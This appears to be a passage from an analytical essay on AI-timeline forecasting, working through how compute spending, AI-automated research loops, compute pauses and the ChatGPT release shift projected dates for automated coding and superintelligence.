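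Plans for total compute also rose. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors a figure of around $600 billion through 2030 in February 2026, and that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion, but warns that the two figures may cover different categories. Quartz (2026) gives $750 billion for the July plan. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), the company's spending then accelerated sharply in the second half of the year.

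The new training budget for 2026 is 68% higher than the old one. If OpenAI's research compute stayed 68% above the path in the study, milestones in the fast period would come about five months earlier, and those well into the slow period would come about 21 months earlier. That would move the one-month time horizon at 50% success from 2033 to around 2031. The real gain is probably smaller, since some of the extra money may go toward higher prices. OpenAI had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice in 2025 when demand exceeded its expectations.

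The early-2026 forecast raised projected spending but kept the slowdown in growth that causes most of the delay. It put training costs at nearly $440 billion through 2030. If that total starts in 2026, about $343 billion remains for 2028 through 2030. Spending would double from 2026 to 2027, then grow only about 1.3-fold a year.

Time horizons have differed more from the study than spending has. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months rather than seven. If the time horizon doubled every four months from GPT-5 on, it would reach one month at 50% success in September 2027, before the slowdown begins, and the four-year delay would disappear. The 80% milestone would come in mid-2028 on the faster trend. In the reconstruction with growth falling to a quarter, the delay to the 80% milestone would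 shrink from eight years to about a year and a half.

The faster doubling is also hard to reconcile with the claim that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. A four-month doubling time means eightfold growth a year. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in power, grew threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Even with chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, compute grew only about 4.2-fold a year. The ratio of the time-horizon growth rate to the compute growth rate, which the forecast treats as constant, seems to have risen.

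One possible reason is the spread of reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, so progress on work that requires judgement may be much slower than the four-month figure suggests.

Berg and Ho's spending level no longer looks far-fetched. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). As a share of GDP, that one company's spending would be about 40% of the Manhattan Project's. The $856 billion in the July plan averages $171 billion a year over five years, a share of GDP well above the Manhattan Project's.

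If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling every year from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would pass the 7.4 gigawatts of Berg and Ho's project in spring 2027. But its rivals are buying on a similar scale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's compute deals at $517 billion. Private investors are supplying the money the project would need, but the chips are still divided between competitors, so pooling them would still bring a gain.

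Both studies leave out the effect of AI speeding up AI research, on which there was direct evidence by late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the size of this effect at Anthropic. Newsroom America summarises the finding as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. METR reports significant uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. A doubling would fall well short of a software-only singularity, but it would mean that software progress already depends on an input that is missing from Whitfill and colleagues' equations and could keep growing after spending on compute slows.

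## When AI speeds up its own development

The models discussed so far mostly treat AI as the product of research, but developers also use AI to write code, run experiments and sometimes choose which ones to run. This creates a loop. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the research, and the extra research raises software efficiency, which increases effective compute further.

When AI speeds up its own development, the resulting feedback loop could make a date shift larger or smaller. An early gain can compound, which should make the shift larger. But the loop also speeds up progress near arrival, so a given percentage gain moves the date by fewer days.

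### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, describes the loop with three equations. One gives the share of research tasks that AI can do:

**f = 1 / [1 + (H / CS)^v]**

Here C is compute and S is software efficiency, so CS is effective compute. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all AI research tasks, and v determines how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. With Kwa's range for v, raising the automated share from 50% to 73% of tasks takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it, so people always have some work left.

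The next equation converts automation into labour:

**research labour = L / (1 − f)**

L is the amount of human labour. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human attention. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks fast enough never to delay the rest. This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a job becomes almost instant, the other parts limit how fast the whole job can go. Kwa guesses that f, the share of tasks AI does, was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which multiplies labour by 1.33 to 2.

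The last equation is the ideas-production equation with this labour in it:

**dS/dt = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)**

The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The middle of Kwa's ranges gives an α of about 0.21, a ζ of about 0.69 and a β of 0.65. With these values, automation has a surprisingly modest effect:

| Share of tasks automated | Research labour | Speed of software progress, same compute |
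|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33× | 1.06× |
| 50% | 2× | 1.16× |
| 90% | 10× | 1.6× |
| 99% | 100× | 2.6× |

Compute contributes much more. On Kwa's path, compute grows about a thousandfold between 2026 and 2035, which by itself multiplies research output by roughly 100. In most of Kwa's simulations, the total increase in research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times.

The loop in this model is also too weak to sustain itself. Once AI does most tasks, doubling software efficiency raises the contribution of labour by a factor of at most 2^(αv), while ideas get harder to find by a factor of 2^β. The largest αv in Kwa's ranges is 0.23 and the smallest β is 0.3, so with a fixed number of chips and people, the percentage growth rate of software always falls. Kwa made deliberately conservative assumptions and left out research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

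METR (2026) has also estimated how much a researcher's overall work speeds up when coding at Anthropic gets faster. It treats research output as a Cobb-Douglas combination of code and everything else, with the share of time spent coding as the exponent on code. In METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.83 times as productive. That is the square root of eight, which corresponds to a researcher spending half their time coding.

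The result hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If extra code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive to produce the observed output. But the extra code is also less useful in that case, so the two effects nearly cancel.

In Kwa's equation, with α at 0.21, multiplying labour by 2.83 speeds up software progress by only about 25%. METR's later assessment of Anthropic describes a possible doubling of the pace of progress, which would require an α of about 0.67, almost twice the top of Kwa's range. So either labour matters more than Kwa assumes, or progress has sped up by much less than a factor of two.

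### What the loop does to a small change

Suppose compute is 5% higher from today on, and compute and staff keep growing at steady rates g and n. Kwa doesn't give a formula for the date shift, but one follows from the equations. After a year or two of adjustment, the whole path slides earlier by

**date shift = (β + ζ) × ln(1 + x) / [(β + ζ) × g + α × n]**

Neither f nor v appears in this formula. Automation increases the gain in effective compute from 5% more compute, but it also speeds up the growth of effective compute by the same factor, so the two effects on the date cancel.

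As in the compute-driven limit, chips that arrive early bring forward everything that depends on them, which here includes the AI researchers. Only the human staff still arrive on their old schedule, so the dates move slightly less than in that limit. With the middle values and Kwa's current growth rates (2.6-fold a year for compute and twofold for staff), a lasting 5% rise in compute brings the arrival date forward by about 17 days, compared with 19 in the compute-driven limit. Kwa expects compute growth to fall to just under twofold a year by the early 2030s, and at that rate the shift approaches 26 days.

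The loop matters for a one-off gain. When software efficiency is growing threefold a year, a new method that makes software 5% more efficient saves 16 days. Suppose that AI alone drives progress from then on, with no new chips or staff. The run with the new method reaches the next level 16 days early, so it starts working toward the level after that 16 days early, and so on. The lead stays at 16 days whether progress speeds up or slows down.

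If growth then accelerates to a hundredfold a year, the lead has to widen from 5% to 23% to remain worth 16 days. An early gain compounds when the percentage lead widens in this way. If the same acceleration had come from many new chips reaching both runs on the same dates, and the lead had stayed at 5%, the gain would bring arrival forward by only about four days.

Real AI development will probably be somewhere in between, because new chips keep arriving on a schedule that AI can't change much. The one-year pulse from the discussion of returns to research left a lead of three and a half days, which shrank to three hours over six years as research input grew. If AI took over all research when the pulse ended, and progress continued from the same pace without new chips, the lead would stay at three and a half days. A pulse shortly before full automation can therefore have a longer-lasting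 effect than one long before it.

Full automation can also make a compute shortage worse, because AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that research output is proportional to (experiment compute)^0.5 × (researchers)^0.3. A fivefold cut in compute then slows research by a factor of 2.2 if the researchers are human, and by a factor of 3.6 if they are AI systems whose number also falls fivefold. Kwa assumes that there is always enough AI labour, so Kwa's equation leaves out this effect.

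### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, effective compute determines which coding tasks AI can do. The model adds AI coders to the human ones, but extra work on one task only slightly makes up for too little on another, so the tasks AI does badly limit total coding labour. The model takes the square root of coding labour to allow for duplicated work, and combines the result with experiment compute to get the rate at which the company can run experiments. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The resulting research effort improves software, which raises effective compute.

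Labour and compute are slight complements in this model, whereas Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas function. Extra coders therefore help less and less if compute doesn't keep up. With everything else fixed, coding labour can raise research effort by at most a factor of 15.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the simulation into three stages:

| Stage | From | To | What mainly drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
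| 1 | Today | Automated Coder | Growth of compute and staff, and early automation of coding |
| 2 | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | Faster coding and better research taste |
| 3 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Artificial superintelligence and beyond | AI research with no need for people |

For the first stage, the December 2025 version extends METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts it for slower growth in inputs, automation, and the possibility that each doubling gets easier. In the model, AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone when it could do as much coding on its own, using up to 5% of the company's compute, as the human coders could without AI.

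In later stages, research taste matters more because experiment compute limits how much the company gains from extra code. In the median case, if AI's taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling would be quicker than the last, and progress could keep accelerating without more compute.

The forecasters' earlier model, built for their *AI 2027* scenario, shows how an unrealistic feedback loop can distort a forecast date. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. With diminishing returns, software growth jumps at first but then falls back as ideas get harder to find. Correcting this and lowering the estimated speed-up from AI before it can fully automate coding together moved the predicted date of full coding automation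 about two years later. Adding experiment compute as an input moved it about another year later.

### Stopping the growth of compute

One of the developers of the AI Futures Model used it to test what would happen if experiment and training compute stopped growing. The existing chips keep running, but the leading company adds no more. The runs use the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters:

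| | Compute keeps growing | Growth stops at the start of 2027 | Growth stops at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Early 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Years from the stop to Automated Coder | 3.2 or 1.2 | About 12 | 2.2 |
| Years from Automated Coder to superintelligence | 1.33 | Well over 5 | 4 |

The earlier stop delays the Automated Coder by about nine years, and the later stop by only about one. The delay after that milestone depends less on when the stop happens, and even the later stop triples the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence. The developer thinks the true slowdown is probably slightly larger, because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research.

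To explain the results, the developer estimated how much of the growth in research effort comes from compute. Interviews and surveys suggest that ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort. A hundred times as much coding labour gives only about twice as much effort. The developer raised this to three times to allow for work other than coding, so a tenfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by √3, or about 1.7.

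| Input | Growth per year now | Growth per year by 2030 | Growth in research effort it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | 3× | 2× | 1.3× to 1.55× a year |
| Human labour | 2× | 1.5× | 1.1× to 1.2× a year |

With typical values of 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for labour, compute's share is ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15), or about 70%. Ho and Whitfill's spending shares and growth rates for OpenAI give a similar figure, 76%. But both calculations depend on rough estimates of how much extra compute helps research, and neither includes labour from AI.

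If compute stops growing, research effort therefore grows at only 30% of its old rate. Software growth eventually falls to 30% of its old rate too, but this takes many years. On the day of the stop, the company has as many chips as it would have had anyway, so research continues at full speed. The company then gradually falls behind the number of chips it would have had. Solving the ideas-production equation with the developer's numbers gives software growth at 76% of its old rate after one year, 55% after three and 34% after twelve.

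Over the first twelve years the average is 49%, which agrees with the developer's estimate of about half. Training compute stops contributing to growth immediately. If it had supplied half of the growth in effective compute, and the other half continues at about half its old rate, then effective compute now grows at about a quarter of its old rate. This matches the simulation, where a wait of about three years becomes about twelve.

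### Why two years make such a difference

A stop in compute growth is a growth shock, so its effect depends on how large the gap in compute becomes before the milestone. By early 2030, a company that stopped adding compute at the start of 2027 would have roughly 5% of the compute it would otherwise have had, compared with about 40% if it stopped in 2029. The later stop also leaves less progress to make before the milestone, and most of that progress happens before software progress has slowed much.

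A simple calculation that leaves out AI labour can separate these effects from automation. It assumes that software supplies half of the growth in effective compute, that the baseline run progresses at a steady pace, and that software slows as just described.

| Growth stops | Automated Coder if compute keeps growing | Average software growth until arrival | Automated Coder after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
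| Start of 2027 | Early 2030 | 47% of the old rate | 2040 |
| Start of 2029 | Early 2030 | 69% of the old rate | Mid-2032 |
| Start of 2027 | Mid-2028 | 64% of the old rate | Autumn 2031 |

The first two rows reproduce most of the difference between the simulated stops. Even without automation, a stop that comes two years later causes a delay of a little over two years instead of about ten. So the timing matters mainly because of how much progress remains, and only partly because AI does more of the research by 2029.

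The full model gives earlier dates in both cases, and for the 2029 stop it more than halves the delay. Automation probably explains much of this, because AI coding labour keeps growing after the stop and makes up for some of the missing compute. The planned growth of compute has also slowed by 2029, so a stop then removes less compute.

Labour is a poor substitute for compute, though. By the developer's estimates, making up for a tenfold shortage of experiment compute would take about 440 times as much coding labour, and the model's limit on what coding labour can achieve raises that figure.

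The last row of the table shows that the nine-year delay depends on how soon the milestone is expected, even if everyone agrees on how research works. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the milestone is that close, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delays it by about three years in the simple calculation, not ten.

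Small changes in spending also don't cause such large delays. Stopping growth eventually removes most of the compute a company would have had, while a 5% cut always leaves 95% of it.

### The August 2026 version

The AI Futures Project changed the model in August 2026 to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, partly to make tests of this kind more realistic. A better algorithm makes a company's AI researchers smarter only after the company trains a new model with it, which takes time and compute. Including this step makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

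It also gives compute another role in the loop. A company with fewer chips has to train smaller models or wait longer for each new one, so its AI researchers improve more slowly even if it has plenty of good ideas. The forecasters say this change lets them estimate the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

They originally added it for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The delay is part of a recommended plan that includes international agreements and a pause, so it isn't an estimate of what less compute alone would achieve.

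The August forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, although the documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns. A date shift between two such runs therefore excludes any slowdown that governments impose in response to an event. If a striking new product attracts investors but also leads governments to restrict training, the shift reflects the added investment but not the restrictions.

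Another correction accounts for AI's contribution to the current pace of progress, which the model used to leave out. As AI began to contribute noticeably, this omission made the model underestimate how fast effective compute must be growing to produce the observed progress in time horizons. As a result, the model's predicted arrival date for the Automated Coder was too early.

The new version can also set the milestone using company revenue or coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) instead of time horizons. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is about 2 today and would be about 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028.

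Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that uplift rose faster, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The forecasters suspect that employees overestimate the effect, and part of the jump came from an unusually strong model.

This short calculation can estimate an arrival date but not how far a change in compute would move it, because it extends uplift over time without modeling what produces it. The full model can estimate both, since it makes uplift depend on effective compute. It still uses the compute forecasts from December 2025, although one of the forecasters now expects more spending than those forecasts assume.

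### When four times the compute only doubles the pace

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a simpler loop to study how long an international pause on AI development could hold. The model covers the time between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, when AI at least matches top experts. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period:

**dF/dt = θ × 10^F × (research compute)^ε**

The middle term represents AI speeding up its own development. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. The exponent ε is the research elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when research compute rises by 1%. Gan sets it to one half, so four times the compute only doubles the pace at any given level of capability.

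This value is an assumption, but it is close to those in the other models. The AI Futures developers estimate that ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, which implies an elasticity of 0.40. The middle of Kwa's range is 0.69. At these elasticities, four times the compute would speed up research by a factor of 1.7 and 2.6, respectively. The comparison is loose because Gan's equation describes capability as a whole, while the other two describe software research.

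In Gan's baseline, compute doubles every six months and the period lasts 18 months. The first 15 months bring AI only halfway. Solving the equation with Gan's parameter values gives the effect of other paths:

| Change at the Automated Coder milestone | Time to TED-AI |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| 5% more research compute | 8 days less |
| Four times the research compute | 11 months |
| Compute stops growing | 32 months |
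| Research pauses for a year while compute keeps growing | 23 months, including the pause |

Quadrupling the compute doubles the pace but doesn't halve the time to nine months, because a shorter period leaves less time for new chips to arrive. The 5% increase saves eight days, compared with 13 in the compute-driven limit, because the extra chips arrive only at the start of the period and can't bring forward the Automated Coder itself.

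A year-long pause in research delays TED-AI by only about five months. During the pause, the company's compute grows fourfold, and afterward its researchers progress twice as fast at each level of capability. This assumes that the company keeps buying chips at the old rate and can use them all immediately.

The chips accumulated during a pause also help rivals. Gan assumes a competitor six months behind the leader that would need 12 months to catch up if only the leader stopped. If both pause for two years while their compute keeps growing, and the competitor then secretly resumes, it catches up in less than six months.

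## The release of ChatGPT, and whether an early gain lasts

In early 2023 Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued about how much the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward. Neither ran a simulation, but they gave enough numbers to use the date-shift formula. Even after they agreed on the amount of money, Habryka's estimate was several times Christiano's, partly because Christiano thought much of the release's effect would have come a few months later anyway.

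### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT. In it, Christiano, who had worked on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) at OpenAI, responds to the criticism that this work made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. He thought RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought other people would have developed it anyway as it came to matter more.

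Habryka replied that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT alone, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano found this unreasonable because GPT-3, better chips, Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI had all affected investment too, and crediting each with an effect that large would add up to far more than the variation to be explained.

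Habryka put AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, about $100 billion of it in new companies and the rest inside organisations such as Google and Microsoft. He thought this total could easily differ by 50% from one year to another, and that half of the difference depended on how well products did. On these estimates, product performance could change investment by $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that change for its effect to reach $10 billion.

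Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. He was happy to accept a rise of $10 billion, which is only 2–5% of $200–500 billion. For a rise of this size, he guessed one to two weeks, or less than a week for a single year's increase. For the release as a whole, he guessed one to four weeks, while Habryka's figure was 8–16 weeks.

The thread also corrects the argument about credits adding up. When causes are independent, their variances add up rather than their sizes. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each push it up or down by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². So an effect of $10 billion from one very successful product isn't obviously absurd.

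### The same inputs in the formula

Christiano assumed a lasting rise of 2–5%. Habryka multiplied the effect of the money by three to five, because he expected a larger share of it than of other AI investment to go directly toward AGI. If we treat his multiplier as a larger rise in frontier compute, the rise becomes 6–25%. The table uses the earlier illustration, in which compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold.

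| Inputs | Lasting rise in compute | Own guess | Shift, independent software | Shift, compute-driven software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's | 2–5% | 1–2 weeks | 3–7 days | 5–13 days |
| Habryka's | 6–25% | 8–16 weeks | 9–33 days | 15–59 days |

Christiano's guess is close to the formula's result, while Habryka's is higher than the result for almost any combination of his inputs. To bring AGI forward by 8–16 weeks through compute alone, the release would have had to raise frontier compute permanently by 24–53% if compute drives software, and by 46–114% if software is independent.

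Slower growth would bring the formula's results closer to Habryka's estimate. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as in Cotra's 2020 forecast, Christiano's inputs give one to three weeks and Habryka's give three to 13 weeks. Neither stated a growth rate, so some of their disagreement could come from different expectations about growth that had little to do with ChatGPT.

For an increase that lasts one year, the estimate of "less than a week" looks high, because the lead from the earlier 5% pulse was small and faded quickly. A week is too low only if AGI arrives during or soon after the year of extra spending, or if that spending attracts further spending.

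### How much money, and for what

Another commenter thought Habryka's total was much too high. If salaries were $300,000 and each dollar of pay came with two dollars of capital, a company that invested $50 billion in AI in a year would have about 55,000 people working on it, but the large technology companies had only 100,000–200,000 employees each. The commenter guessed that the total for the major companies was about $50 billion.

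If the total is only $50 billion, the same $10 billion is 20% of it, and the formula gives 27–48 days. But Habryka had defended the $10 billion as a plausible share of a much larger total, so anyone who lowers the total should probably lower the $10 billion as well.

Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, on news that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. That figure came from a company that estimates web traffic. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers another figure much more reliable. It came from people with knowledge of the numbers, who said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. That was still very fast growth, but it supports the upward revision less strongly.

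It matters more whether the money served frontier AI. Habryka's factor of three to five is the share of the money ChatGPT attracted that goes into frontier training and research, divided by the same share for all AI investment. If those shares are 20% and 5%, the factor is four. He had earlier guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research, though with huge uncertainty.

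A factor of this size is easy to believe because frontier budgets were small compared with $200–500 billion. Even in 2024, OpenAI reportedly spent about $4 billion on compute for training and research. A tenth of the $10 billion would have raised a budget of that size by 25%, the top of Habryka's range. The percentage would be lower if the money were spread over several frontier developers.

The two also disagreed about which event to remove from the counterfactual run. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so by his account RLHF accounted for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect, because ChatGPT's impact came from being easy to talk to when people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to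 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon seemed to test whether imitation could replace RLHF, because the commenters believed it had been trained without RLHF. Habryka thought the chatbot behaved too badly to be a viable product, which suggested that imitation could not replace RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. One badly behaved product isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations, and it is weak evidence about the effect of releasing ChatGPT.

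### The chance that rivalry mattered a great deal

Habryka also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition. Within about two months of the release, Google had told one of its AI teams to prioritise a response, according to a memo that Fortune (2023) describes. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* credits the release with a "code red" at Google, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI and a rush by Chinese technology companies to build their own chatbots.

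A small chance of a large effect can dominate an average. Suppose there is a 90% probability that the release brought AGI forward by five weeks, and a 10% probability that the race it started made frontier compute permanently four times as high as it would otherwise have been. In the compute-driven limit, this permanent increase brings AGI forward by a year. The average gain is then nearly ten weeks, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case. If the race only doubled compute, the average gain is about seven weeks.

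So a tail of this kind is enough to get from Habryka's inputs to his estimate. But he gave no probability for it, and someone who put the chance at 2% instead of 10% would get about six weeks, even with the fourfold increase.

More rivals can also slow the frontier down. They compete for the same chips and researchers, and dividing a given supply of chips makes the largest possible training run smaller, as Berg and Ho's pooled project illustrates. Christiano suspected that having more people enter the field mattered more than the change in dates. Habryka worried that regulation would be harder with both Google and Microsoft racing. Another commenter thought such companies might welcome rules that burdened smaller competitors.

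### Investment brought forward

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to a large gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do. That gap was going to close anyway, probably with the release of GPT-4 if nothing else closed it first. He therefore thought it more reasonable to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Google may have been close to releasing a chatbot too. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that Google's chatbot was not yet good enough to release under the company's name, but that Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". Pichai had an obvious reason to present Google as close. But Willison also cites reporting that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly so that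 other companies would not upstage it, which suggests that OpenAI thought those companies were close.

A simulation can model this by having investors react in both runs, but three and a half months later in the run without ChatGPT. The result depends on whether they react with a one-off jump in spending or with faster spending growth.

With a one-off jump, the run without ChatGPT catches up as soon as its own investors react, so the release amounts to a pulse of three and a half months. Under the assumptions of the earlier pulse example, 5% more research compute over that period gives a lead of about a day when the pulse ends and an hour six years later. Even a 50% increase gives a lead of only 11 days at first and ten hours after six years.

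If investors respond by increasing spending faster from then on, the run with ChatGPT builds up a lead during those months and keeps it. In the compute-driven limit, the shift is

**date shift = T × (g′ − g) / g′**

where T is how much sooner the reaction came, g is the growth rate of compute before it and g′ the growth rate afterwards. The table sets T to three and a half months. For independent software, it again assumes that software efficiency grows threefold a year.

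| Yearly growth of compute, before and after the reaction | Lasting lead in compute | Shift, independent software | Shift, compute-driven software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×, then 5× | 7% | 9 days | 15 days |
| 2×, then 4× | 22% | 30 days | 53 days |
| None, then 4× | 50% | 59 days | 3.5 months |

The last row gives the upper limit on the effect. If the same reaction would have come three and a half months later anyway, the release can't have moved AGI by more than three and a half months, however large the reaction was.

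Christiano's rule of thumb in a related discussion fits the middle row. He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, since building chips, training people and developing products all take time. By that rule, an early gain of three and a half months shrinks to seven or eight weeks, which is still more than his estimate for ChatGPT. The two figures are compatible if ChatGPT was only part of what made AI look good, alongside image generators and coding tools that were improving at the same time.

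Two other people argued over the same issue in a later debate about AI companies. One held that releasing a product some months early brings transformative AI forward by at least that many months, because the extra money, talent and AI assistance compound. The other replied that later demonstrations and products would have attracted that money and talent anyway, and that bringing each of these forward by three months can't bring transformative AI forward by more than three months.

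The same person described two simple pictures of what limits investment. In one, after people get excited about AI, they need a fixed amount of time to raise money, change jobs and build things, so exciting them earlier moves everything earlier. In the other, investment depends on how good the best available AI is, so it hardly matters when ChatGPT came out as long as GPT-4 arrived on the same day. The truth is probably somewhere in between. During those few months, the companies that mattered most already had enough money to work at close to full speed.

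Some guesses were much higher than Habryka's. One commenter thought the existence of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had brought the arrival of AI forward by three to five months, mostly through the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. For that to be true, by the reasoning above, competition from Anthropic must have sped up those releases by at least three to five months, or caused something that would never have happened without it.

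### Whether a lead grows or fades

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues against Christiano that small early steps can have large consequences later. It illustrates this with an exponential curve that an early gain shifts upward, so that dangerous AI arrives much sooner. Critics pointed out that the "small" gain in the drawing equaled between a third and a half of all the time remaining. On an exponential curve, a gain that puts progress a week ahead today makes dangerous AI arrive a week sooner.

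Conjecture also warns that safety researchers' contributions add up even if each researcher dismisses their own as small. This is right and fits the formula, since ten independent gains of a week each come to ten weeks if they all last.

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, compared simple hypotheses about progress that differ on whether an early gain lasts. In one, progress follows an underlying trend, so a large advance today doesn't change what we should expect in ten years, and the early gain disappears. In another, advances arrive at random and build on each other, so the gain lasts in full. A third falls between these: researchers draw advances from a limited stock, so using one early leaves fewer for later.

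In their data, a large advance did not seem to affect the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which is some evidence that early gains last. But the work was preliminary and unpublished, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. It also mostly covered technologies whose progress had not slowed, where a limited stock would be hardest to notice.

### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of hardware, money or ideas that developers could use to improve AI quickly but haven't used yet. If developers hold back from large training runs while chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, the first to stop holding back can make a bigger jump, which undoes part of the delay. An early gain can also partly fade, because a developer that scales up early has less room to scale up later.

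Christiano thought this recovered most of the benefit that avoiding RLHF would have had by slowing AI down. He also valued time close to the arrival of powerful AI more highly, because safety researchers could then study the systems that posed the danger. If one of those later years is worth two years now, losing a year now and regaining half a year later breaks even. He still thought faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful on balance, though less so than it would be without this effect.

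In Gan's model, a company that pauses research for a year makes up about seven months of the lost time by using the chips it added during the pause. If it also stopped adding chips, the delay would be the full year.

People disagree about whether unused ideas build up in the same way. Conjecture cites chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it reason step by step. Players of the text game AI Dungeon used it a few years before it became widely known, and Conjecture thinks this delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano replied that the method became popular around the time models were good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect on dates. If he is right, the idea was not much of an overhang in the earlier years, because nobody could have gained much from it.

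### A model in which pausing backfires

A simple model from the 2023 debate about pausing AI shows how an overhang might make a pause backfire. It measures capability in powers of ten, as the sum of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each has a limited pool of possible gains. An explosive takeoff begins when the total reaches 36, or 10³⁶ units of compute.

Takeoff always begins at the same total, so developers who have used less of one pool by then must have used more of another. If they pause work on algorithms but keep buying chips, more software gains are left when takeoff begins. AI systems that do research can then make those gains very fast.

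The published runs change investment instead, which has a similar effect. When developers use up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff, the top speed of progress during takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 powers of ten a year. The model's author then adds the effect of larger training runs, which leave the developer with more chips for running AI researchers. Research speed rises with the fourth root of investment, so 16 times the investment doubles it. With this effect included, the top speed rises from 24 to 52 powers of ten a year.

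If this is right, it weakens part of the case for spending early. Investing more before takeoff uses up the overhang in money but leaves a larger overhang in software, which AI researchers can use fastest. The exception is when investment would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway. In that case, early money that goes only into larger training runs changes neither the start of takeoff nor its speed.

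The author chose several parameters arbitrarily and warns that the speeds are illustrative. Raising investment growth in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model also made takeoff faster, but the author did not think this was enough to confirm the simpler model.

A commenter objected to the fixed size of the investment pool. Chip production for AI was growing so fast that the amount developers could spend on a training run doubled every couple of years. Spending early gives the pool less time to grow, so the model understates the benefits of doing so. Another objected that technical limits set the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls it. Governments that had coordinated a pause could perhaps also keep progress slow afterwards.

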